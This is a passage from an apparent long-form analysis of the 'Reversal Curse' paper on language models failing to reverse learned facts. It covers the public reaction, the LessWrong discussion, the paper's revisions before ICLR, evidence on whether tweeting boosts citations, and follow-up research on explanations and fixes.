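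He therefore called the result "such a clear, sharp failure in reasoning" that it tempted him to stop writing about large language models altogether. In his view, the field needs new ideas, perhaps neurosymbolic ones, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. (His own summary gets the example the wrong way round. He wrote of a system that knows Tom is Mary Lee's son but can't work out that she is his mother. GPT-4 knew who the mother was, and could not name the son.)

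Marcus printed a comparison Evans had sent him, which showed that GPT-4 could answer the reversed question once the fact was in the prompt. He replied that this was nice but beside the point, because "you shouldn't have to ask it that way to get the answer you need". That is a reasonable complaint about a product, since someone who asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is doesn't know the answer and so can't put it in the prompt. But it is weaker as support for the diagnosis. If the models lacked the ability to reverse a relation, they should fail even when the fact is in the prompt, and in that case they were almost always right.

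His other precedent fits less well than he claimed. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Marcus took this as "directly anticipating the new paper". But Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about which thoughts a mind can have, and their two example thoughts are different claims, one of which may be true and the other false. In the reversal experiments, the two sentences state the same fact. GPT-4 could certainly form both sentences, but a model that learns the fact in one form does not produce it in the other.

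Language Log drew a conclusion similar to Marcus's. The post called the paper one of the clearest recent arguments for neuro-symbolic AI, or failing that, against the hope that language models will solve everything if they get big enough. The second claim is much easier to defend, since the largest version of GPT-3 was no more likely to give the right answer than the smallest. Berglund and colleagues had encouraged the first claim in their introduction, which compares language models with a traditional knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, and notes that such a database respects the symmetry of "A is B".

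Several commenters on Language Log thought the models might be right to be cautious, because "is" so often doesn't express identity. One of them, Dennis Paul Himes, pointed out that English usually marks the difference. The definite article in "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" picks out one person, while the indefinite article in "Socrates is a man" puts Socrates in a group. Another, Thomas Shaw, wrote that a model that always reversed such sentences would be just as bad, and that a model able to reason should be able to tell the two cases apart.

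J. W. Brewer found a fault in the paper's example. Scholz is the ninth Chancellor of Germany only if the count begins with the Federal Republic in 1949. Counting from unification in 1871, the ninth was Friedrich Ebert. The word "was" also suggests that Scholz had left office, but he was still Chancellor in September 2023. These problems don't affect the experiments, which used invented people and descriptions, but they make the George Washington sentence in the thread a clearer illustration than the one in the abstract.

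A commenter called AntC half remembered a novel about an artificial brain with the same defect. The novel was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), and the character with the defect is a small boy. He has heard a lesson in his sleep and can recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but when asked which river is the longest in Africa, he doesn't know. Huxley's point was that the boy had learned a string of sounds. Marcus and his opponents disagreed about whether a language model's facts are like that.

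### The result as a matter of look-up

Two days after Evans's thread, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind posted his own, which another reader copied into the comments on the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations go on inside a trained model, and he found the result "pretty unsurprising". He argued that a model stores "A is B" as an entry in a look-up table that leads from A to B, and that nothing in the training creates the separate entry needed to get from B to A.

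He described how such an entry might work for Tom Cruise. The model reads the name in two pieces, "Tom" and "Cruise". An early attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, records at the position of "Cruise" that "Tom" came just before it. A later neuron responds to that combination, prompting the model to write "Mary" and storing "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" as the words to come. Once the model has written "Mary", later attention heads carry the rest of the name to the positions where it is needed.

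None of this helps with the reverse question, which requires the model to recognise "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as an input and then write "Tom". A model recognises names mostly in its early layers, using the weights that lead into a neuron, and writes them mostly in its late layers, using the weights that lead out of a neuron. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adjusts the weights for recognising his name and writing hers, but it gives no signal to the separate weights for recognising her name and writing his.

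Nanda offered this as the intuitive picture and had not traced the circuit in a real model for the thread. But it does account for the oddest part of the data, which is that Berglund and colleagues found no rise at all in the probability of the right name. Two unconnected entries would produce that result, whereas a vaguer explanation, such as that reversal is hard, would suggest a small rise.

He could not think of a fix or see a reasonable way for a model to implement the symmetry. Another commenter proposed an admittedly unreasonable way, which was to represent two equivalent things by opposite vectors, so that X₂ = −X₁, and treat "is" as multiplication by −1. Multiplying either vector by −1 then gives the other. The commenter also saw that this fails when a third thing is equivalent to the first. In that case X₃ = −X₁, so X₃ equals X₂, and multiplying X₂ by −1 gives X₁ rather than X₃.

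Nanda and Marcus agreed on more than their tone suggests. Nanda, too, wrote that when a model detects or writes particular words it "has no notion of a variable that can take on arbitrary values". They disagreed about how a model handles a fact given in its prompt. Nanda thought that a model given "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and asked to complete "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of" does use something like a variable, because it finds the subject of the first sentence, whatever that is, and copies it. He suspected that people reverse facts in a similar way, by recalling the fact and then working on it as if it were in front of them. Marcus regarded the model's success as template matching.

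*Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a blog post from 18 October, took the look-up view further. It compares a model's internal state to a processor's registers, which hold only a few items at a time. As the model reads, it loads the facts that have been most useful for predicting similar text. It loads many facts for "Tom Cruise", who appears often in the training data, but almost none for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because her name is rare and the model had no reason to use capacity on her. Asking the model about her son without context is therefore like asking a stranger in the street. The post argues that logic happens only in the prompt, so the result concerns memory and is no cause for alarm.

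Rarity probably lowered GPT-4's score on the celebrities' parents, since one name in each pair is famous and the other usually isn't. But it can't have caused the effect that Berglund and colleagues measured in their controlled experiment with invented people. There, each description appeared in the training data as often as the name that went with it, and the models still failed in both directions. Nanda's explanation covers both experiments.

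The blogger also appealed to human memory, being usually able to picture the face that goes with a name but often unable to find the name that goes with a face. Marcus rejected this kind of comparison in a footnote. He argued that nobody would want a calculator to be slower and less accurate at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100 × 13 just because a person would be, and that computers should make the best use of the information they have. The human comparison suggests that something that reasons can have a one-way memory, but it has no bearing on whether anyone should accept one in a machine.

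### Whether tweeting a paper brings it readers

The copied wording in Ben's Bites shows that the thread reached at least one newsletter, but not how many people read the paper because of the thread or would have found it anyway. Papers shared widely on social media also tend to be cited more, but good papers attract both shares and citations. To separate the effect of sharing from that of quality, researchers have to choose at random which papers to promote.

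In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Jessica Luc and colleagues (2021) took 112 papers on heart and chest surgery and had a network of surgeons tweet a randomly chosen half. After a year, the tweeted papers had gained 3.1 citations on average and the others 0.7. Several of the researchers belonged to the network, which exists to publicise the journals in question, so they were testing their own work. The effect is also very large for a few tweets. Phil Davis, who writes about academic publishing, reanalysed the study for the blog *The Scholarly Kitchen* in 2020, after it had appeared online, and found no citation benefit.

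A larger trial found a much smaller effect. In *Twitter promotion is associated with higher citation rates of cardiovascular articles* (2022), Ricardo Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues randomly split nearly 700 papers from the journals of the European Society of Cardiology into two groups, and the society's accounts promoted one of them. After a median of about two years and nine months, the promoted papers had a 12% higher citation rate. Here, too, the people running the trial had an interest in the journals doing well.

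Trevor Branch and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. They were life scientists with far more followers than most researchers. From each of 11 journals they picked ten sets of five papers published in the same month, tweeted one randomly chosen paper from each set and kept the other four as controls. Immediately afterwards, people downloaded the tweeted papers between 2.6 and 3.9 times as often as the controls. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers enjoyed tweeting and presumably wanted it to work, which makes their result more credible.

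The results of the last two trials are closer than their titles suggest. An increase in citations of about 10% would fit both, and 110 tweeted papers are too few to distinguish an increase of that size from chance. There is better evidence for an effect on readership. The downloads show that a tweet from a well-known account sends people to a paper, at least for a short time, though most of them never cite it.

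None of these trials involved machine learning, where researchers post papers before peer review and many rely on social media to find new work. For *Tweets to Citations*, Iain Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,000 machine-learning papers that two popular accounts had shared between December 2018 and October 2023, and matched them with papers from the same year and venue on similar topics. The shared papers had a median citation count two to three times that of the matched papers. But the study was observational, and if the people running the accounts are good at spotting papers that will matter, the papers they chose would have been cited more even if nobody followed them. Matching cannot remove that effect, so two to three times is best read as an upper limit on how much sharing increased citations.

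Evans's thread also differed from the posts in all four teams' trials, where someone who had not written a paper announced it and moved on. Evans was announcing his own team's work, and within days Karpathy and Nanda had each posted an interpretation of it to their own large followings. Those posts gave even people who had scrolled past the original thread a reason to look at the result. An argument over what a result means may bring in more readers than an announcement, but researchers can't randomly assign papers to receive one.

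## The LessWrong post and the ICLR paper

Berglund and colleagues wrote almost nothing new for their LessWrong post. They begin by explaining that it is a copy of the paper's introduction, then give the abstract, the introduction, and links to the paper, the code and Evans's thread. Machine-learning researchers who opened the paper on arXiv that week therefore read much the same first pages as alignment researchers who opened the post.

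The authors could do this because the introduction doesn't depend on the reader caring about AI risk. It explains why the result matters by appealing first to logic and then to patterns in training data that a good learner ought to pick up. A few LessWrong readers asked what the result had to do with alignment, and the authors answered in the comments.

The post copied only the front of the paper, so some people commented before looking at the details of the experiments, which are further back, many of them in appendices. The commenter who had objected to the word "is" admitted doing this when an author asked about the design of Experiment 1. Another commenter predicted that a weaker model, such as OpenAI's "ada", or more aggressive training would give a different result. An author replied that the team had trained ada and had also trained Llama-1 aggressively, and that "It's all in the paper".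 The commenter had thought ada was about a third of its real size because of a blog post at the top of a Google search.

### Which words the models learned to predict

The most technical question in the thread was which part of each sentence the models had learned from. OpenAI's fine-tuning service took examples in two parts, a prompt such as "Daphne Barrington is" and a completion such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Customers could choose whether the model learned to predict only the completion or the prompt as well.

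Let A be the name and B the description. Training on the completion alone raises

log P(B | A)

while training on the whole text raises

log P(A) + log P(B | A) = log P(A, B)

where P(A, B) is the probability of writing the name and then the description. With the first method, a model trained on sentences that begin with the name gets no practice at writing the name. Its failure to produce that name later would then be much less interesting, because nothing in the fine-tuning would have taught it to write the name at all.

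Two commenters discussed the blog post whose author had apparently got GPT-3.5 to reverse an invented fact about Tom Cruise. They thought that Berglund and colleagues had used the first method, and that the blog post's author had instead trained on the whole text. One of the paper's authors replied that the team had also trained on both parts and that the appendix said so, "although maybe we should have emphasized this more clearly". In response, one commenter crossed out an earlier comment and no longer knew what the blog post's author had done differently.

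The correction strengthens the paper's result. The models were trained to write "Daphne Barrington", but when given her description, they still did not give that name a higher probability than a random one.

The exchange led one commenter to worry that more and more researchers were using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although the company did not guarantee that it would stay the same. If OpenAI began training models to predict the prompt from the completion because this improved performance, experiments like this one would be wasted. Berglund and colleagues were partly protected against this because they repeated Experiment 1 on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model that they trained themselves. Its accuracy in the reverse direction was also near zero at every setting they tried.

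### Whether fine-tuning was to blame

Another commenter argued that Experiment 1 is more informative about fine-tuning than about language models. On this view, a large model has learned during its main training that "Daphne Barrington" is nobody in particular, so fine-tuning must both teach it who she is and override what it learned earlier. Weaker models might learn such facts more easily because they have less to unlearn. The commenter also predicted that if the invented facts had been part of the main training of a very strong model, the order in which each fact was stated would matter less, or perhaps not at all.

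An author cited two findings against this prediction. Grosse and colleagues had found the same dependence on order in the main training of their models, and Experiment 2 had shown a gap in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any fine-tuning. The second is weaker evidence because Experiment 2 does not test the effect directly. The prediction about weaker models fits the published results poorly, since the smallest GPT-3 model failed to reverse facts just as the largest did.

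Two days after the post, Allen-Zhu and Li published better evidence from experiments with models trained from scratch. These models had no earlier training to overcome, yet they also failed completely in the reverse direction. This greatly weakened the objection but did not settle it, because the commenter's prediction was about very strong models and these were much smaller than GPT-4.

### The Tom Cruise example

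Berglund and colleagues used Tom Cruise and his mother as an example in the abstract and the first figure. A commenter pointed out that this was a bad example because people refer to his mother by different names. If many pages that mention her use another name, GPT-4 may fail to recognise "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" for a reason unrelated to word order. The commenter thought most of the paper's other examples were fine.

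One of the authors agreed that the example was "not well chosen", and wrote that the team had not known about the problem when they published the paper and in hindsight should have highlighted another example. The problem does little to weaken Experiment 2, which used 1,573 pairs, but it matters for how people understood the result. The example of Cruise and his mother appeared in the thread, in The Decoder's headline and in Nanda's explanation, so anyone checking the finding would probably start with it.

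Readers also supplied their own examples. One had asked ChatGPT what work Ed Witten won a Fields Medal for in 1990, and it answered that he had never won one. When the reader asked who won the Fields Medal in 1990, its answer included Witten. The reader was glad to have an explanation, and the reversal curse may be the right one, but the two questions differ in more than their order, since the first is about Witten's work and presupposes that he won the medal.

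Another reader spent about ten minutes adjusting prompts until GPT-3.5 could pick Cruise from a list of similar celebrities. The reader took this as evidence that the model has trouble retrieving the name, not with the logic. This is plausible, because with Cruise's name in the prompt, the model can start from him and recall his mother, which is the direction it knows. But the example covers only one name and one hand-tuned prompt, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

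### Whether people can do it

The authors did not know whether the reversal curse applies to people, but discussion in the thread led to a reasonable way to test it. Someone would ask one large group who Tom Cruise's mother is, ask a different group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and compare the scores. The groups must be separate because a person who has just answered one question can easily answer the other, as a model can when the fact is in its prompt. An author liked the idea and offered to include the results in a future version of the paper if someone ran the experiment.

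The commenters disagreed about what it would show. One expected people to do worse on the question about the son, since they store the information under the celebrity. Another expected the opposite, because people recognise many names that they could not produce unprompted. More of them might therefore get from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to "Tom Cruise" than the other way round. For the same reason, this commenter thought, more people might know who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born, although sentences usually put Einstein first. A fair test would need pairs in which both halves are equally familiar, unlike celebrities and their mothers.

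An author mentioned in the comments that someone had told the team about a neuroscience study that might show a kind of reversal curse in animals, and added, "I haven't read the paper yet." The later version of *The Reversal Curse* has an appendix on recall in humans, which ends by citing a study of primates that often failed to transfer what they had learned from one order of events to the other. This is probably the same study, which would make it the clearest case of a reader's tip ending up in the paper, though the author did not say whether the tip came from LessWrong.

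### Reversed text and the "half-baked" complaint

The commenter who suggested training on reversed text argued that a transformer doesn't have to be trained to predict the next word. Researchers can hide any part of a text and train the model to fill it in, and chatbots are one-directional only because their training always hides what comes next. The commenter proposed reversing a random half of the training texts and expected this to have little downside, because predicting earlier words is also useful training. Another commenter proposed adding to every document a copy with the words in reverse order.

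The sharpest complaint in the thread came from a commenter who called the research "just a bit too half-baked" for the amount of discussion it had received, which included a link from *Marginal Revolution*, a widely read economics blog. Everybody expected reversed text, or a model that reads in both directions, to remove the effect, the commenter argued, and both ought to be easy to check. If the effect remained, much of the discussion would have to start again. The commenter later added a note that the two fixes did seem to work.

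The complaint is partly fair, because a small test of reversed text by fine-tuning would have been affordable. Berglund and colleagues report that the OpenAI runs for the first two experiments cost about $100 each. Reversing the text during a model's main training would have been too expensive, and they give cost as their reason for not testing that stage at all.

One version of the fix needed hardly any testing. When the training sentences put the description first, GPT-3 could already supply the name almost every time, so a model trained on ordinary sentences in both orders would almost certainly manage both. Nobody knew whether training on text with its words reversed, which isn't normal English, would help a model answer normal questions. The authors could also defend leaving this out, because success with reversed text would not be a counterexample as they defined it. But readers who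 want to judge how serious the limitation is also need to know how easily it can be fixed, and they could not learn that from the paper.

A commenter in the same thread raises a more basic objection, that nobody had shown that the reversal curse matters. The commenter argues that when a system falls short of an ideal, the ideal may be wrong, unless the shortfall also hurts the system's performance at something people need. In the commenter's view, few people care about Mary Lee Pfeiffer in her own right. If more did, they would write about her, the training data would contain the fact in both orders, and the model would learn it. The commenter would be surprised if any fix led to large gains on a benchmark not built to require reversal, except perhaps trivia quizzes.

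One author accepted much of this but replied that it doesn't apply to everything people want from language models. Benchmarks consist of things people already care about, so they tend to test well-documented facts. A model doing new scientific research may depend on a fact that is recent, underrated or misunderstood, which may appear in few documents and in only one order. This seems the right place to look for harm from the reversal curse, but neither side had measurements. Berglund and colleagues list the curse's practical impact among their suggestions for future work.

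### Two workshops and a poster

Meanwhile, the paper also took the usual academic route, going first to two workshops at NeurIPS 2023, another of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, where researchers often present work that they also plan to publish elsewhere. One workshop, ATTRIB, was on tracing a model's behaviour back to its causes. The other, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was that year about failures of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The paper suited that theme well because Berglund and colleagues had set out to prove a negative result. Their entry at that workshop has an early version of the abstract.

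ICLR accepted the paper by Berglund and colleagues as a poster, the usual form of acceptance there. Only a small share of papers get a talk. The conference took place in May 2024, more than seven months after the LessWrong post.

ICLR reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote the papers they judge, but any reviewer who had followed the discussion on X in September would have recognised this paper's title and could have named its authors. They might also have read Karpathy's or Marcus's opinion of it before forming their own. This could have helped or hurt the paper, since a reviewer who has heard a result discussed for weeks may find it either important or obvious.

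### How the paper changed

The LessWrong post preserves the abstract and introduction as they were in September 2023, so readers can see what the authors later rewrote.

| Passage | September 2023 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | Olaf Scholz, ninth Chancellor of Germany | Valentina Tereshkova, first woman in space |
| "Basic failure of logical deduction" in the abstract | Yes | No |
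| The same phrase in the introduction | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract mentions that models can reverse a fact in the prompt | No | Yes |
| If "A is B" is in the data, "B is A" is | "more likely to appear" | "intuitively more likely to appear" |
| Tom Cruise in the abstract | Yes | Yes |

The most important change is to the claim about logic. The first abstract mentions a failure of logical deduction twice, once for the fine-tuned models and once for GPT-4 and the celebrities. Berglund and colleagues dropped both mentions from the final abstract and instead say that the models do not generalise a common pattern in their training data. They also add that models can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in the prompt. Ben's Bites had overlooked that exception in September, when the abstract did not yet include it.

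The phrase fits better in the introduction, where the authors present it as "one perspective" and then qualify it. They kept the idea, however, and still write in a footnote to the later version that the current way of training language models seems to fail at basic logical deduction from the training documents.

The word "intuitively" is a smaller concession of the same kind. Berglund and colleagues' second description of the failure relies on a pattern that they did not measure and that a LessWrong commenter had called "non-obvious." They now present the pattern as an intuition, which is more accurate, but the argument that the models should have learned it still depends on that intuition.

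Tereshkova is a better example than Scholz because being the first woman in space does not depend on where one starts counting and will always be true. The abstract misspells her name as "Tershkova" the second time it appears, and the misspelling remains in the conference proceedings.

The Tom Cruise example stayed in the paper even though the authors had admitted in the LessWrong comments that they regretted it. He and his mother are still in the final abstract, and GPT-4's failure to name him is still the first figure in the later version of the full paper. Someone who reads only the paper has no way of knowing about the regret.

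The post can't show what changed in the body of the paper, but the discussion of Allen-Zhu and Li must have been added later, because their work came out after the post. The later version describes that work as similar to Experiment 1 but with training from scratch. The authors did not yet have this answer to the objection about fine-tuning when they replied on LessWrong.

The later version also reports two ablations, which repeat an experiment with one thing changed. The authors probably added at least one of them after the first version, since the sentence that introduces them contains the phrase "an two ablations", as if someone had edited a sentence about one ablation.

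In the first test, the team enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per group, each worded 100 ways, and trained the smallest GPT-3 model on it once. The model gave the right name 99.9% of the time when the training sentences put the description first. It gave the right description only 9.8% of the time when they put the name first, which the authors attributed to the greater variety of wordings. When the model was tested in the reverse order, both scores were 0.0%. Guessing at random among 100 names would give about 1%, so more data had not helped the model reverse the facts.

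For the second test, the researchers used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts only a short string of numbers placed before the text. They trained a Llama-1 model this way on 30 wordings of one fact about Daphne Barrington, always with her name first. Then they measured how well the model predicted her name after her own description and after other people's descriptions. If the model had linked the description to her, it should have predicted her name better after her own description. Averaged over ten training runs, the two results were almost the same.

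The argument over the Tom Cruise blog post had lacked a comparison like this, in which a model gains no advantage by simply producing the name more often. An author had raised the possibility of that effect on LessWrong but did not mention this test, which suggests that the team had not yet run it. The test is small, with one fact and one model, and prompt tuning is less like the way models normally learn facts than ordinary fine-tuning is.

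Neither the paper nor ICLR's entries for it support crediting any of these changes to the conference's reviewers or to the LessWrong commenters. One commenter had asked how the effect could be "a basic failure of logical deduction". Berglund and colleagues thank 17 people by name for comments and critiques, including Roger Grosse, whose own group had found the effect, but they don't link any of them to a particular change. The NeurIPS entries still have the old abstract and the ICLR proceedings have the new one, so the timing fits both explanations.

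In the acknowledgements, the authors also thank "SERI MATS", as MATS was then called, for "extensive support across the duration of this project", and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety work, for part of the funding. The affiliations under the title are universities, Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute, with one author listed as independent, and do not include MATS. The paper also credits two authors with helping on an "information hazard review", a check on whether publishing a result could do harm. Few machine-learning papers have one, so readers who noticed it might have guessed that the paper came from an AI safety project.

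### What acceptance could add

The result had spread before the conference, so acceptance at ICLR cannot have caused this early attention. Marcus, Karpathy and Nanda had all given their views within about a week of the thread. The later LessWrong comment listing five follow-up papers dates three of them to 2023, so other researchers had begun testing the reversal curse and looking for remedies months before the poster session.

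Publication at ICLR may also have helped by giving other researchers a peer-reviewed version to cite, which matters to those who are wary of preprints. It may have helped the several fellows who were starting research careers, too, because employers and universities count such papers. Acceptance does not show that the reviewers repeated the experiments, and the misspelling of the cosmonaut's name suggests that nobody had read even the abstract very closely.

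Writing the paper to conference standards probably helped more than having it accepted. In 2024, Evans advised people in alignment to make their work look like a publishable paper even if they never submit it, and the LessWrong thread supports his advice. When commenters asked which words the models had trained on, or whether the team had tried a small model, the authors could answer in a line or two because the details were already in the paper. If they had written only a post, they would have had to find the settings in their code, and readers would have had to take their word for it.

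## What machine-learning researchers did with the result

By November 2023, two months after Evans's thread, other researchers had begun to publish work on the reversal curse. Some tried to explain it, some tried to remove it, and others used it to test new kinds of language model. This section covers only a selection of these papers.

### Why one weight rises and the other doesn't

Berglund and colleagues had suggested, but not proved, that the reversal curse occurs because training on "A is B" doesn't train a model to predict A after B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved this for two very small models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. The team, which includes the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Michael Jordan, presented the work as a poster at NeurIPS in December 2024.

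The smaller of the two models reads one word and predicts the next. In its simplest form it is a square grid of numbers, called weights, with a row for each word it can read and a column for each word it can predict. Let Θ_AB be the weight in row A and column B. The probability of B after A is

P(B | A) = exp(Θ_AB) / Σ_v exp(Θ_Av)

where the sum runs over every word *v* in the vocabulary. Every weight in this formula comes from row A, so training on "A B" changes row A and nothing else. With a learning rate η, one training step adds η(1 − P(B | A)) to Θ_AB and subtracts η·P(*v* | A) from the weight of each other word *v* in that row. The probability of A after B depends on row B, which contains Θ_BA. No training example has asked the model to predict anything after B, so row B stays as it was.

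In a real model, each word is a vector (a list of numbers) rather than a separate row, and all the words share the same weights Θ, so training on one could in principle help with another. The score for B after A is aᵀΘb, where a and b are the vectors of the two words. Leaving aside small corrections for the other words, a training step adds a multiple of abᵀ to Θ. This raises the forward score in proportion to |a|²|b|² and the reverse score in proportion to (a·b)². If the vectors have a length of about 1 and point in random directions in a space of *d* dimensions, the first quantity is about 1 and the second averages about 1/*d*. With 768 dimensions, as in a small GPT-2 model, the reverse score rises on average by roughly 1/768 as much as the forward score.

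Zhu and colleagues proved a result of this kind under harder conditions. Their training data had every pair but one in both orders, so the model had many examples showing that the relation is reversible. Let L be the model's loss on the training data, a measure of its error, and L_rev its loss on the one reversed pair it never saw. If *d* is large enough, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

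at every time *t* during training, where ε can be as small as one likes if *d* is large enough. Suppose ε is 0.01 and training cuts L to a thousandth of its starting value. L_rev is then still at least 93% of what it was at the start.

The other model is a one-layer transformer trained on sentences of three tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Examples are "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for opposite relations such as "parent of" and "child of". The probability of a fact in the order it was trained on approaches 1, but the probability of the reversed fact never exceeds that of a random guess, 1/M, where M is the size of the vocabulary.

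This second proof relies heavily on the simplifying assumption that the model's prediction depends only on the entity it has read, not on the arrow. The model therefore can't use the fact that the two arrows are opposites, however many examples it gets. The theorem explains why training on one direction does not improve the other by default, but it does not rule out a full transformer learning the rule.

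Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on a larger model by training a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The probability of the missing reversals stayed the same or fell. The weights for those reversals were close to zero, while the weights for everything in the training data were large.

Researchers also considered training with a loss function that treats both directions alike. The drawback is that a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John". LessWrong readers had made much the same point about the word "is".

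The mathematics also covers chains of facts. If a one-layer model learns A → B and B → C from separate sentences, it does not become more likely to give C when asked about A unless it first writes out B. Zhu and colleagues present this as an argument for letting models write out intermediate steps. The result also fits the low scores on the harder test in *Taken out of context*, where models had to combine information from two documents.

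### Recall that starts from a name

The LessWrong reader who got GPT-3.5 to pick Tom Cruise from a list had suspected that the problem was retrieval, not logic. Lin, Fu and colleagues tested this idea in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) by fine-tuning six open chat models on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, then asking about them in open-ended questions and four-option multiple-choice questions.

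| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The ranges cover the six models. Lin and colleagues scored open answers by how many of the right words they contained, so a model can score a few per cent on them without getting any question right. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%.

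The second row supports the LessWrong reader's view. Models trained on sentences with the name first could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but they usually picked it from four options. The third row is stranger, because models trained with the description first could name the composer of an invented symphony when asked directly, yet did no better than chance when choosing the name from four options.

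Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models wrote one with a name as its subject between 70.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A model trained on name-first sentences can go through the options, recall each person's description and look for a match, but a model trained on description-first sentences has no description to recall when it starts from a name. One model trained on description-first sentences, asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton and chose him, although the right answer, Uriah Hawthorne, was among the options.

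The authors conclude that the reversal curse is probably a problem with recalling facts backwards, and they offer the multiple-choice scores as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand that A and B are equivalent. This seems a fair correction to the phrase "basic failure of logical deduction". But the scores don't contradict Berglund and colleagues' narrower definition, because including the name among the options lets the model work forwards from it.

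The habit was hard to train away. Lin and colleagues extended training from 3 passes through the data to 20, which didn't help. Separately, they added multiple-choice examples about other invented people, which helped only with those people.

### The same person under two representations

Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that language models have a version of what neuroscientists call the "binding problem", the question of how a brain joins information held in different places into a single object. On their account, a model uses one internal representation when it reads a person's name and another when it is about to write the same name, and nothing connects the two.

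Wang and Sun's evidence starts with an experiment that represented each entity by a single vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained models on facts about one group of entities in both orders and facts about another group in only one order, then tested them on the second group's facts in the missing order. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked it first would score 1 and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.975. They had learned to reverse facts without seeing those particular facts reversed in training.

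Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. The accuracy of standard models fell to 0.0%.

Wang and Sun's success without names is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' work, because one of the successful models had a single layer. Zhu and colleagues' proof relied on a model that ignores the relation, which may explain the difference. But their 24-layer model also used one token per entity, and it failed. It had 140 pairs to learn the rule from, while Wang and Sun's models had facts about at least 2,500 entities and trained for up to three million steps. Scale is therefore a plausible explanation, though neither team tested it.

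Wang and Sun blame a second problem as well, which they call entanglement. Similar names set off some of the same components inside a model, so learning about one person disturbs what it has stored about another. Let *a* and *b* be the model's representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer below. One training step changes *a* by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

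The first term is the update that *a* needs. The second term belongs to the other person and grows with α·β, the overlap between the two patterns.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers built models that addressed each problem in turn. One, based on Yann LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. It could reverse facts it had seen in only one order, but it did worse with more layers, and the deeper versions' performance fell to near zero when 20 entities shared each part of a name. Adding a memory layer that gives each name its own slot improved the results greatly.

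Wang and Sun acknowledge how much help the models had. The researchers had to know in advance where the entities were in each sentence, and the memory layer relies on the assumption that each thing has exactly one name, which it shares with nothing else. Tom Cruise's mother would be a problem because she goes by several names.

They also tried to answer the objection that nobody needs reversal. A model that learns that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z can work out 8, but it then has to store the result so that a later question about Z leads to 8, and this takes a reversal step. On puzzles with roughly 400 to 6,500 such facts, their model beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading reasoning models of early 2025. This shows a use for reversal beyond celebrity trivia, although the comparison favours their model, since they had designed and trained it for these puzzles while the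 other two had to read thousands of shuffled facts in a prompt.

### Filling gaps instead of predicting the next word

The earliest fix in this sample came from Renmin University of China in November 2023. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that next-word prediction caused the curse. They used GLM, a family of language models that can also be trained to fill gaps in a text from the words on both sides. If the gap falls on the name in "Daphne Barrington directed the film", the model is trained to predict the name from the film.

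Lv and colleagues fine-tuned GLM and Llama models on the name-first facts from *The Reversal Curse*, then asked for the names.

| Model | Training method | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Filling gaps | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next word | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Filling gaps | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Next word | 72.0% | 0.0% |
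| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Next word | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | Next word | 58.7% | 0.0% |

GLM, like Llama, scored zero when it was trained to predict the next word, but it scored higher when it was trained to fill gaps, so the training method made the difference. Comparing only gap-trained GLM with Llama would not have shown this, because the difference could have come from the models' design or history. The gap-filling models scored higher in the reverse direction than in the forward one because a name is shorter and easier to match exactly than a description.

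They then adapted Llama to learn by filling gaps during fine-tuning, which raised its reverse score by about 70 percentage points. The method also helped with backward versions of school maths problems, and with translating from English to Chinese after training on Chinese to English.

### Reversing a sentence with its names intact

The LessWrong thread had left open whether a model could apply what it learned from reversed text to normal questions. Golovneva and colleagues at Meta found that it can, as long as the reversal keeps names intact.

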